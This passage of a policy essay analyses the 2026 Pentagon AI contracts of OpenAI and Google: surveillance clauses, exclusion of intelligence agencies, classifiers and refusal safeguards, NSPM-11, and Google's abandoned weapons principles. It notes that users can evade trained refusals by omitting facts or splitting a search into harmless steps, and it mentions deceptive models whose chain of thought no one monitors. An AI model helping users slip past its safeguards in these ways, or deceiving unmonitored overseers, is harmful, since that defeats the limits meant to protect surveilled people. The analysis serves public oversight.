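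Axios' *Scoop* reports that the earlier reference to "private information" would have left data from brokers available, including people's locations and browsing. The amendment covers both buying and using "commercially acquired" data, which makes it harder to argue that it restricts only buying. It leaves unclear whether data without names is "personal or identifiable", although a phone's location at night usually reveals where its owner lives.

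Some critics dislike the phrase "The Department understands" because it is weaker than a plain prohibition. But it also helps OpenAI by putting the department's own reading on record, which the published weapons clause does not do. If officials later read the same words differently, they would have to explain why in court.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the new language "a significant improvement" on surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, thought it was "no guardrail at all". He doubted that the department would consider it surveillance for a model to build files on private citizens from federal and commercial databases.

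### A search for everyone who visited a mosque

Suppose an Army analyst who works outside the intelligence agencies has a file of phone locations from a data broker. The analyst asks OpenAI's model to list every phone that was at a certain mosque in Ohio on Fridays over the past six months, and where each phone was overnight.

| Question | Wording of February 28 | With the amendment of March 2 |
|---|---|---|
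| Does the limit apply to this analyst? | The compliance duty applies only if the search is an "intelligence activity" | Yes |
| Does it cover bought data? | Doubtful, because the department can deny that data on open sale is "private" | Yes, if phone locations count as "identifiable" |
| Is this a forbidden activity? | Only if the monitoring is "unconstrained", and this search has a fixed place and period | Yes, in the ordinary sense of "deliberate tracking" |
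| Result on the department's narrowest reading | Allowed | Allowed |
| Result on OpenAI's reading | Forbidden, if Mulligan is right that such analysis is illegal | Forbidden, whether or not it is illegal |

The department could argue that the law permits the search and that the amendment's opening words therefore permit it too. It could also argue, as Carson has suggested, that "tracking" and "monitoring" mean following people over time, while this search is a single question about stored records. That argument reasonably describes a search for everyone who was there on one afternoon, but it fits poorly when the search covers six months of Fridays.

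Incidental collection is a weak excuse for surveillance of a mosque in Ohio, where an analyst would expect most visitors to be Americans. It would be a much stronger excuse if a search for a foreign suspect at a mosque in Cairo also returned data on some American tourists. In either place, the clause may not protect a foreign student, who is usually not a U.S. person under FISA.

A court would probably find that the amendment forbids the Ohio search and that the February wording does not. But the department would decide first, and an ambiguous clause is riskier for OpenAI than for the department. If OpenAI ended the contract over the search and a judge later accepted the department's reading, OpenAI might owe damages. A company that thought it had a 60 percent chance of winning might well decide not to contest the search.

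### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced on March 2 that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Mulligan named the NSA, the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery.

The exclusion of the NSA may be the most valuable term because it does not depend on anyone's reading of surveillance law. If the department adopted a new theory of FISA, the NSA would still need OpenAI's consent. OpenAI can give that consent, and Mulligan has said that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". An OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), defended the exclusion as a way to start with less sensitive work and said the company's leaders had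 promised to announce any change.

Carson doubted that the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep the models from agencies whose analysis the military needed in the war with Iran. He co-founded a political action committee that Anthropic partly funds, so he isn't a neutral observer. But the two sentences OpenAI published don't include the exclusion, and an affirmation might be a contract clause, a letter or a remark in a meeting. Alan Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify this only by releasing the contract.

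Even a written exclusion may leave gaps. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the department to run a search for it. Military units also do work that resembles intelligence. US Cyber Command is not among the agencies Mulligan named, but Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, once led both the command and the NSA at the same time. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with the command when it announced the exclusion.

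DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in a voluntary government program for testing AI models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Testing a model is different from using it to search Americans' data, so the report does not show that OpenAI has dropped the exclusion.

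### Later changes to the terms

When Axios reported the amendment, its sources said the parties had not yet formally signed it. In September, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents that the site had obtained through a lawsuit. They include a version of OpenAI's contract dated February 27, in which the government had blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight". OpenAI's spokesperson said the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines, including the one on mass domestic surveillance.

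The Intercept did not report finding the March 2 amendment among the documents, and no further change to the surveillance terms appears to have become public by early December 2026. If the unpublished parts of the contract define "surveillance" to include searches of stored data, that would answer most of Carson's objection. If they use FISA's definition, that would largely confirm it.

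## OpenAI's technical safeguards as a limit outside the contract's wording

OpenAI's best reply to critics of its contract is that its red lines depend mainly on what its systems will do. In a LinkedIn post that Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces, Katrina Mulligan wrote, "Deployment architecture matters more than contract language." Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said on X that he would "rather rely on technical safeguards" than on documents if he could have only one.

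The reply is strong because a model that refuses to pick targets will still refuse if the department rewrites Directive 3000.09, even though OpenAI's weapons clause changes with the directive. In the earlier cost model, rewriting the policy gains the user nothing when software blocks the use. The department would have to either persuade OpenAI to change the software or find another model.

The reply still depends partly on the contract. OpenAI says its agreement includes these safeguards, but none of them appear in the passages it published as "the relevant language."

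### What OpenAI says it kept

The first safeguard is cloud-only deployment. The models run in data centers, and military users send them requests over a network. OpenAI does not install copies on "edge" devices such as aircraft and drones. This mainly protects the red line on autonomous weapons, because a drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio needs its software on board. OpenAI argues that any fully autonomous weapon would require edge deployment, and that its contract therefore could not permit one.

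That claim is too strong. Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon by who picks the target, regardless of where the computer is. If a model in a data center picks each target from video and sends the coordinates to a drone, no person has chosen the target. The drone would be useless without its radio link, and the delay would matter against a fast-moving target, but much less against a building or a parked missile launcher.

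Anthropic turned down a similar arrangement in its negotiations. According to Hvylya's summary of The Atlantic's reporting, the company thought the distinction between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient", since commanders can now coordinate drones from elsewhere. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, adds that Anthropic expected any weapons use of its models to run in the cloud anyway. If so, a cloud-only rule does little to limit the military. Shoker, in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, thought OpenAI also needed to clarify what it means to "direct" a weapon, given the company's work on a Pentagon trial of drone swarms.

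Cloud-only deployment does almost nothing by itself to prevent surveillance, because analysts can search phone records from a desk with a cloud model. But it keeps the model on servers where OpenAI can run other safeguards between the user and the model.

Those safeguards make up the safety stack, over which OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion". They include training models to refuse some requests. Mulligan wrote that OpenAI controls "what types of requests the models refuse", and the company says it won't supply models without safety training. Trained refusals could protect all three red lines, including the one against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But a model can base a refusal only on the request it receives. An analyst can leave out that the phones in a request belong to Americans, or split a search into ten steps that each look harmless. A model that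 scores a thousand people for an agency has no way to check whether an official will weigh each score or accept them all.

The stack also includes classifiers, separate programs that check requests or answers for signs of a forbidden use and can block them or flag them for human review. OpenAI says it can update these, and according to Mulligan, the contract lets the company make changes "at our discretion" if its models aren't refusing what they should. Classifiers are probably OpenAI's best protection against the use of its models for surveillance, because it can adjust them as analysts find new ways to ask.

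If forbidden requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will flag mostly legitimate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the department sends a million requests a day, of which 100 involve forbidden surveillance. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 95 forbidden requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If it blocks everything it flags, the department loses about 10,000 legitimate requests a day. If it only alerts OpenAI's staff, they have to read more than 100 requests for each forbidden one they find.

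They also need access to what the classifier flags, because a classifier can work correctly on a classified network without its developer learning anything from it. OpenAI says its setup lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", and Mulligan says the contract promises OpenAI visibility into how the department uses the models. Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution. Thezvi wrote that Anthropic's Claude Gov model also had trained refusals and classifiers, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. But Judge Lin found that Anthropic could directly see neither the department's use nor the model's risk scores, and that finding deserves more weight because Lin had evidence from both sides.

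As a last safeguard, OpenAI is sending engineers with security clearances, and it says that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". These staff could help enforce any of the red lines, because they may know which unit is making a request and why. But a clearance does not entitle its holder to see every operation, and OpenAI's public account does not include staff numbers. The Intercept reported that a contract document dated February 27 also lets OpenAI send the engineers to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, to help personnel set up and use the system. Engineers whose main task is to make a model useful to a command are in an awkward position if they need to report that command for misusing it.

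### When a safeguard blocks a lawful use

If the Army analyst asks for a list of phones that were at a mosque in Ohio, the department's lawyers might consider the search lawful while OpenAI's classifier blocks it. The contract allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Tillipman asks which provision controls in such a case and describes the tension as unresolved.

The published permission does not clearly oblige OpenAI to make its model do everything that is lawful. Someone who buys a truck may use it for any lawful purpose, but the seller hasn't promised that the truck is capable of every lawful use. On this reading, "the AI System" means the system OpenAI delivers, including its refusals. The department could answer that a system that refuses lawful requests is defective, like a truck that stops by itself on public roads. If the unpublished contract expressly gives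 OpenAI control of the safety stack, a court would probably apply that specific term over the general permission, as the judges did in the NASA satellite case. If it doesn't, OpenAI's position is weakest for refusals it adds later, because the department had no chance to consider them when it accepted the system.

thezvi reported that Anthropic and the department fought so hard over "all lawful use" because of a belief that the phrase would make it illegal to design a safety stack to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. In the same post, thezvi cautioned that this belief may be wrong.

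Altman gave his staff a more reassuring account. On February 27, hours before he announced the deal, he told them that the government would not force OpenAI to make the model comply if it refused a task (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). He repeated this on March 3, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. The safeguard prevails if the contract contains that assurance, but if the assurance was only an understanding between negotiators, it may not hold after they leave.

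At the same March meeting, Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* reports that he said the department would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. He had already said on X that OpenAI would turn the system off if the department broke the rules, but not because OpenAI disagreed with a lawful military decision.

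These statements are consistent if OpenAI chooses in advance which kinds of request to refuse and never makes exceptions for or against a particular operation. But the refusal still happens during an operation. A classifier that blocks a search while a commander waits is much closer than a purely contractual limit to the veto the department feared from Anthropic. If OpenAI's safeguards work as it describes, OpenAI has more operational control than Anthropic had under its contract terms. The department may have accepted this because it trusted OpenAI, or because it didn't expect the safeguards to block anything it wanted.

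A working safeguard also means that the department, rather than OpenAI, has to act first. Without one, OpenAI would have to discover the Ohio search, decide that it broke the contract and risk a lawsuit by pulling out. If a classifier blocks the search, the analyst gets no list, and the department has to go to OpenAI and argue for it. The surveillance amendment of March 2 would help OpenAI in that argument, because the company could say that the classifier only enforces a limit the department had agreed to.

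### NSPM-11 and suppliers that can block a use

President Trump's memorandum of June 5 makes such a conflict harder for OpenAI to win. Section 2(c) requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Companies must also be unable to disable or degrade such a system, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

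The wording is ambiguous. The words about approval may apply to the whole list, in which case a safeguard that the government approved when it accepted the system is acceptable. They more naturally apply only to modifications, in which case government approval does not excuse a supplier's ability to prevent use. OpenAI could reply that a refusal prevents one use and leaves the rest of the system available. It could also point out that section 2(d) forbids unlawful surveillance, so a safeguard against it serves the memorandum's own policy, but that argument does not cover a search that the department considers lawful.

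OpenAI's freedom to update its classifiers is the most vulnerable of its safeguards. An update that starts blocking a common kind of request is a material modification on any ordinary reading, and OpenAI says it can make such changes at its own discretion. Google's agreement with the Pentagon, by contrast, requires Google to adjust its filters.

As a penalty, section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against these policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies may end them for default, which puts the supplier at fault, or for convenience, without assigning fault. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year at a time. Because a classifier blocks the same kind of request every time, an official might call its normal operation a pattern, though a single blocked search would hardly be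 one.

The memorandum does not amend OpenAI's agreement by itself. Tillipman told Breaking Defense, in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, that officials would have to put the policy into each contract, and that she was waiting to see "what that looks like in a clause". Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, agreed that the memorandum's effect depends on the contract's wording. OpenAI's technical safeguards were supposed to matter more than contract language, but they may depend on new contract language.

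### The contract papers released in September 2026

The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's agreement labeled P00003 through its lawsuit. It lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a separate document signed by both sides on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day.

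OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans denied this, saying the department had proposed the wording in an earlier draft, but OpenAI had rejected it and the final agreement did not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for executed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the refusal wording was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the government would provide the "correct document" later, but gave no definite date.

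No report that the government has produced the executed text had appeared by early December 2026.

OpenAI's account is plausible. The signed page shows that the company agreed to something called P00003, and the released text may be an earlier draft under the same number. But on that account, the agency released the wrong document, confirmed it and then withdrew the confirmation, which makes it an unreliable source on what it signed. The Pentagon's denial was also narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with the company, which leaves open whether an earlier version contained it.

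Even if OpenAI is right, the draft suggests what the department wanted. "Minimal" safeguards could still include some refusals. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, and any military customer would want that refusal removed. OpenAI could remove hundreds of such refusals and keep three for the red lines. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". If the department did agree to delete the phrase, that is some evidence that OpenAI can defend its safeguards in a negotiation.

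The February 27 version, which covers classified networks, keeps the heading about mission models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. The government also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. That section could contain OpenAI's right to run classifiers and monitor use, which would be the best support for its public account, but it could equally set out the department's oversight of OpenAI. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received for Google and Elon Musk's xAI. This is weak evidence that OpenAI got better terms, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

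### Remedies under an Other Transaction agreement

If the safeguards fail, OpenAI has to rely on legal remedies, which depend on the type of agreement. OpenAI did not identify the type when it announced the deal. DefenseScoop reported that the department gave the company a $200 million prototype "other transaction" agreement in June 2025. The February terms appear to amend that agreement, which now runs until June 2027, according to the contract database HigherGov.

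This agreement, like Anthropic's, falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main contracting rulebook. The table draws on Tillipman for the legal differences and on Poulson for the last row.

| | Ordinary federal contract | Other Transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clauses | The regulation supplies them | The parties write their own |
| Disputes | The Contract Disputes Act applies | The act does not apply, though the parties may copy its procedures |
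| Performance during a dispute | The supplier must typically continue | Depends on the agreement |
| Ending the deal | The government can end it for convenience | Depends on the agreement |
| Spending record on USASpending.gov | Usually public | Exempt from disclosure |

This freedom could help OpenAI, which might have negotiated a right to suspend service as soon as it suspects a breach, a right an ordinary supplier would rarely have. But OpenAI might also have negotiated very little, and no standard clause would then supply the missing rights. The government's power to carry out section 3(b) is also uncertain, because its right to end the agreement for convenience depends on what the parties wrote.

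OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department violated the terms. Tillipman objects that "by the time termination is exercised, the conduct has already occurred". The Ohio search would take minutes. OpenAI might learn of it months later, if at all, and the Army would still have the list after the contract ended. Termination is also a crude response to one bad search, because it takes the model away from every other user in the department. If commanders had come to depend on the model, the government might try to use the law to keep it, as officials reportedly considered doing with Claude.

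Losing the contract's revenue would not stop OpenAI from leaving. Mulligan put the deal's value at a few million dollars, against annual revenue of more than $20 billion. The larger danger is retaliation like that Anthropic faced. Altman answered "Yes, I am" when someone on X asked whether he worried that a dispute over legality could end with OpenAI being labeled a supply chain risk. He said the company would take on that fight if it had to.

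Because of these limits on termination, a safeguard that works at the moment of use is more valuable than any remedy. But OpenAI's full discretion over its safety stack also leaves it free to weaken that stack. The company promises not to deploy without guardrails but has not publicly committed to any particular one. Altman told staff in March that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also told them he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If the department asked OpenAI to stop blocking searches like the one in Ohio, the company could do so by adjusting a classifier, with no contract amendment to publish and no change to the red lines on its website.

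## Google, from published principles to a Pentagon contract

In 2018 Google publicly refused to develop AI for use in weapons, a broader limit on weapons than Anthropic or OpenAI sought in their 2026 negotiations with the Pentagon. Google gave up that position in two steps, first rewriting its principles in February 2025 and then, in April 2026, signing a Pentagon contract that mentions mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without clearly forbidding either. The contract reportedly also requires Google to help adjust its safeguards when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it has full discretion over the safeguards around its models.

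### The principles of 2018

Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, and the company let the contract lapse. Days after confirming that decision, Google published its AI Principles, which listed four "applications we will not pursue".

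| What Google would not build | What decided whether a project was covered | Who could loosen the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm | Google's judgment of whether benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Google, case by case |
| Weapons and other technology mainly meant to injure people | The words of the limit | Google, by rewriting the list |
| Surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms" | What states and international bodies accept | Those states and bodies over time, or Google by rewriting the list |
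| Technology whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Treaties, court rulings and general agreement among states | The same |

The weapons limit ruled out a missile guidance system regardless of treaties, government policy or changes in the law. The limit's weak point was the phrase "principal purpose or implementation". A general-purpose model that drafts emails and also ranks bombing targets doesn't have injury as its principal purpose, though a critic could argue that a military version does. Google also listed military work it would continue, including cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

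The surveillance limit was harder to apply, because nobody keeps an official list of internationally accepted norms. Treaties protect privacy in general terms, but governments disagree about what they permit. A good deal of bulk collection may be acceptable if a norm is whatever most governments do, whereas the standards human rights bodies ask governments to meet rule out much ordinary intelligence work. Android Police (2018) dismissed the phrase "internationally accepted norms" as "doublespeak" on the day Google published it.

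The reference to international law was firmer, since treaties and courts have settled some questions, such as whether an army may deliberately attack civilians. But Google ruled out only technologies "whose purpose contravenes" principles of international law. A face-recognition system sold to manage a border has a lawful purpose, even if the police later use it to find dissidents.

Both references were floating, but no single government could rewrite the standards behind them, so in that respect they were safer than a limit tied to Pentagon policy. However, Google decided for itself what the norms were and whether a project violated them. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that chief executive Sundar Pichai had not specified how the company would be held accountable for following the principles.

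The principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, according to Alexander Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, over the 2026 contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) credits the commitment not to support specific uses. There seems to be no public record of Google refusing a project because it violated an accepted norm of surveillance or a principle of international law, though Google may have done so privately.

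### The revision of February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list, including the fixed limit on weapons, but kept a weaker reference to international law. Human Rights Watch (2025) concluded that the earlier red lines no longer applied.

In 2018 Google said it would not build technology whose purpose contravened international law. Under the new wording, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with "user goals", social responsibility and principles of international law. A company can carry out due diligence on a sale, find a problem and go ahead anyway. When the user is an army, its goals may conflict with the other two standards, and Google did not say which of the three takes priority. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating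 From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called what was left an "almost meaningless reference to human rights".

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, announced the change in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI was becoming as pervasive as mobile phones, that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks for it, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. The last reason is the most relevant to weapons, because a company that wants democracies to stay ahead has some reason to help arm them. But they did not mention weapons or surveillance, so they never explained why the competition required dropping the limits on both.

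In a later interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis said "Nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental thing had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 text doesn't support this, because Google applied that test only to the first item on its list, and the weapons limit had no exception for beneficial weapons. Turner objects that a promise to weigh each case when it arrives is not a principle, since nobody could violate it.

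Hassabis made a better argument when discussing DeepMind's earlier attempt to secure independent oversight from Google. He said that people who write bright-line rules years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. The 2018 limit would have stopped Google from building a weapon for a democracy under invasion, and many people would think that a mistake. This is a good reason to revise a limit when circumstances change, but a weaker reason for a company to keep the power to do so alone and with immediate effect.

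Google had kept the power to revise its principles from the beginning. In 2018 it announced "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", so the later revision did not break any of the original terms. The gym chain that could rewrite its own arbitration rules was in a similar position, except that its employees had an agreement they could take to court. Google changed its own promise, with little consequence beyond public criticism, whereas the danger with Pentagon policy is that the customer will change the standard.

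In 2018 Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, also signed a public pledge to take no part in developing, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support others who did. The text belongs to an outside group, the Future of Life Institute, so Google can't change it by revising its own principles. But signers face no penalty for ignoring it. Turner argues that signers who stayed at Google after the 2026 deal should explain how staying fits the pledge, renounce it or quit.

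### The terms of April 2026

Google signed the deal on April 27, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended the company's existing Pentagon contract, one of the four awarded in 2025, to cover Google's Gemini models on classified networks. The agreement is not public, and its reported wording comes from The Information, a technology news site whose account other outlets repeated.

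The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". As in the department's other AI contracts, this permission adds no restriction beyond existing law. According to The Jerusalem Post, the parties also agreed that without "appropriate human oversight and control", the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, or mass surveillance inside the United States.

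The phrase "is not intended for" describes a purpose. If a ladder's label says it is not intended as scaffolding, a builder who uses it that way has not broken a promise to the manufacturer. The label mainly protects the manufacturer if somebody falls. Google's wording might work the same way. If a Gemini-guided weapon killed the wrong people, the company could say it had never offered the model for that use.

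"Should not be used for" is stronger, but lawyers who want to create a duty usually write "shall not" or "may not", and Turner considers "should not" non-binding. Google's lawyers could answer that the sentence begins with "the parties agree", and that people don't normally agree to advice. A court might take that argument seriously. However, both sides had experienced lawyers who could have written "shall not", and the department had just spent months fighting Anthropic over binding prohibitions, so the department probably chose the softer verb on purpose.

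The table compares four ways of writing a limit on a use, X.

| Wording | If the department uses the model for X |
|---|---|
| The system is not intended for X | No breach; the statement is still true |
| The system should not be used for X | Probably no breach |
| The department shall not use the system for X | Breach |
| The department shall not use the system for X without appropriate human oversight | Breach only if the oversight was inappropriate, which the department judges first |

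As the last row shows, a stronger verb would have fixed only part of the problem. Google's sentence covers only uses without "appropriate" oversight, and Directive 3000.09 also leaves "appropriate" undefined. The qualifier seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the sentence would not even discourage mass surveillance of Americans as long as officials supervised it properly. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* remarked that some people would oppose these uses with or without oversight.

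eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that another provision gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". This makes it harder to read "should not" as binding, because a court would see that the parties had considered Google's power over operations and denied it. The provision doesn't necessarily cancel a prohibition, since a supplier can sue over a broken promise even if it had no power to stop the operation. Google also remains free to object to illegal decisions, because the provision covers only "lawful" ones, though the government would decide first whether they were illegal.

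The last reported provision requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Some duty of this kind is reasonable, because filters designed for the public would block much legitimate military work. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI interprets the provision more broadly, as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. The published reports don't settle whether Google could refuse a particular request.

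If Gemini declined to list the phones that visited the Ohio mosque, the department could tell Google that the search was lawful and ask it to change the filter. Google would have no clear prohibition to cite. OpenAI could at least refuse, if its account of its contract is right. Under Google's terms, the technical safeguard also depends on the customer's wishes, because the department would have to do little more than ask for a change.

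Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance and Google's gave none, though he cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. That is a fair judgment of their legal force, but Google's sentence covers more than OpenAI's weapons clause, because it names target selection and does not depend on whether a law or policy requires human control.

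### Google's defense

A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company supports government agencies in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. The spokesperson added that Google remains committed to "the private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". The statement did not include the words "and control", which appear in the contract.

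A consensus is another outside standard, and one that could easily end. The Pentagon is part of the public sector, so if it changed its position on autonomous weapons, there would no longer be a consensus for Google to honor. Google also defended its "industry-standard practices and terms", but those terms were standard largely because the Pentagon had demanded them. In January, it had set out to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

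Google had practical reasons to accept. Anthropic's refusal had led to a designation that could cost the company billions of dollars, and Google might have faced similar legal and business risks if it had also refused. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials also doubted Google's reliability because it had withdrawn from Maven. Google was trying to overcome that reputation, so it was in a poor position to ask for a veto.

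The best evidence in Google's favor is that in February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to convert spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. So a year after deleting its weapons pledge, Google apparently still turned down some weapons work.

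Turner accepts that this review had an effect but doubts that it can control the classified contract. Reviewers could see what a drone-swarm contest was for, but under a general license for lawful purposes, the department doesn't submit each new use to Google, so the company has nothing to review. This reply is strong because Google's revised principles rely on assessing "specific work", and the contract gives the company little of it to assess.

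### The objections of Google's staff

More than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter on the day Google signed. They wanted the company to refuse all classified work, arguing that nothing else would prevent misuse of its AI. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter later had about a thousand signatures. That was still far fewer than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists, which made organizing harder.

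Turner signed the letter but thought that refusing all classified contracts was the wrong limit. He had already written a 25-page alternative that would bar the company's AI from systems that select and engage targets without "appropriate human control over each engagement". This wording also relies on "appropriate", but it covers every engagement, and a neutral auditor would check compliance. The company would also refuse to turn bulk data into files on people who were not already identified subjects of investigation.

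If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the legal memoranda behind the intended uses. Such a term would have helped with the bulk collection of phone records after 2001, which the government justified with a secret legal opinion. The government would have had to show its supplier the opinion or do without the supplier's help.

Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on April 1. He says Hassabis referred it to two senior policy employees, who had not evaluated it when Google signed the contract. Turner acknowledges that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations, but his reading of the contract doesn't depend on them, and Bullock reached a similar view.

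He also disputes the reassurance Google offered by describing the arrangement as "API access", meaning that users send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it. The provider can normally examine those requests, but Turner guesses that Gemini runs on servers inside an isolated government network, so Google cannot see them. That would also remove a safeguard against deception by the model. He expects any credible safety case for Gemini to rely on people reading its chain of thought, the notes in which a model works through a problem. He argues that by default the military would have no trained staff doing this.

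Turner writes that René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security, resigned over the deal. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's departure in June. In October, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. The departures do not appear to have changed the contract.

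### What the other suppliers accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" in classified systems in February, before OpenAI. On May 1 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals for "lawful operational use" with Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a newer company. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the department added Oracle hours later. It published none of the contracts.

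These companies supply different things, so the same phrase may matter more in some contracts than in others. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run data centers that can host other developers' models, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Reflection had not publicly released any model by July. A developer such as Google can train its own model to refuse some requests, while a company that only hosts a model has fewer ways to limit what the model does.

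The agreements may also differ in wording. A person familiar with one of them told the Associated Press, in a story carried by SecurityWeek, that it called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously and required uses consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The source did not name the company. The rights requirement probably repeats existing law, but the oversight provision could add something if it is phrased as a duty. OpenAI confirmed that its deal was the one it had announced in early March.

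In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the department had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic (Warren, 2026). If it had, that would weaken the claim that it excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term. She requested answers by July 20. She also urged Google and six other suppliers to publish their contracts in full (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026). As of early December, neither request appears to have received a public answer.

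The contract papers that The Intercept obtained in September show that Google was to lead seminars for the Pentagon on "responsible AI" deployment. They don't include Google's agreement for classified networks, so the terms of the April amendment are known only from press reports.

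## Safety frameworks that depend on what competitors do

The Pentagon can ask Google to loosen a safeguard, but a rival developer can cause the same result without asking if the safeguard depends on how careful other developers are. These competitor clauses appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published a framework.

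Developers write these frameworks themselves, and nobody can make them comply except under some new legal duties in California and the European Union. In a competitor clause, the other party is the rest of the industry, which never agreed to the clause and may not know that its conduct affects another developer's safeguards.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

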